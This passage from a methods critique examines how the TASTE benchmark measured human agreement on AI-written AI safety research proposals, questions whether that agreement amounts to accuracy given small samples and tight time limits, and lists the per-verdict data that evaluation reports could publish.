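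*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each one. The aim was to build a test of whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. After researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs, their most confident preferences matched those of people outside the discussion 68% of the time.

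The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The gold label for each pair is the preference of one researcher, who was confident after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. For many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person who set the label. They excluded ties, which left 85 pairs. They think this method slightly underestimates agreement because people use the scale differently.

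The 77% measures agreement between people, although it is presented as an estimate of human accuracy. It would measure accuracy only if the researcher who set the label was always right. It also covers only clear cases, because the filters removed pairs where that researcher was unsure or saw little difference.

The estimate is less precise than one from 85 independent pairs, which would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, so each proposal appears in three or four pairs on average, and some appear in as many as ten. One unusual score can therefore affect several pairs. A design effect of 2 would widen the margin to about 13 points, which matters for the comparison with AI models, the best of which scored 60%.

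Researchers may have agreed so little at first because they had too little time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The ten-minute figure matches the schedule, which allowed 90 minutes for scoring 15 proposals and 60 for discussing them. But experienced researchers may also disagree about which research is worth doing, however long they have. Giving a random half of them an hour per proposal would help show which explanation is right. If agreement stayed low in that half, lack of time would be an unlikely cause.

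### What a report should publish

Most of the estimates above use assumed variances because papers usually publish only averages. If papers also published a table with one row per verdict, readers could calculate the actual variances.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| An anonymous code for the evaluator | Estimate ρ, and check whether a few people drive the result |
| Codes for the question and for any passage it shares with others | Test whether the effect holds across questions |
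| The model, its output and the gold label | Recalculate every rate, and find mistaken gold labels |
| The verdict, confidence and time taken | Apply a different threshold for approval |
| The position of the item in the evaluator's session | Look for learning and fatigue |
| How the researchers assigned items to people | Check that both models got comparable evaluators and questions |
| Excluded verdicts, with the reason for each exclusion | Repeat the analysis with everyone included |
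| The analysis plan and any later changes | See which decisions came after the data |

Liu and colleagues come close to this. They released all 68 dialogues, the judges' responses with names removed, the analysis code and the schedule that assigned judges to dialogues, so anyone can add the missing story effects to their model. They also list their departures from their preregistered plan, which said they would exclude people who failed a comprehension or attention check but did not specify the checks. Of the 31 exclusions, 29 were for reading faster than 400 words per minute, a limit the plan had not mentioned. Readers can judge whether this rule mattered only if the excluded verdicts are available too.

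Anonymous codes may not protect evaluators in a small study. If all ten programmers are students at one university, classmates may recognise them from their degree subject and a few written comments. Researchers can leave out such details and still publish the verdicts used in the statistical analysis. They can also restrict access to more sensitive data. Baig and colleagues, for example, share their researchers' scores and comments only with AI safety researchers who ask for them.
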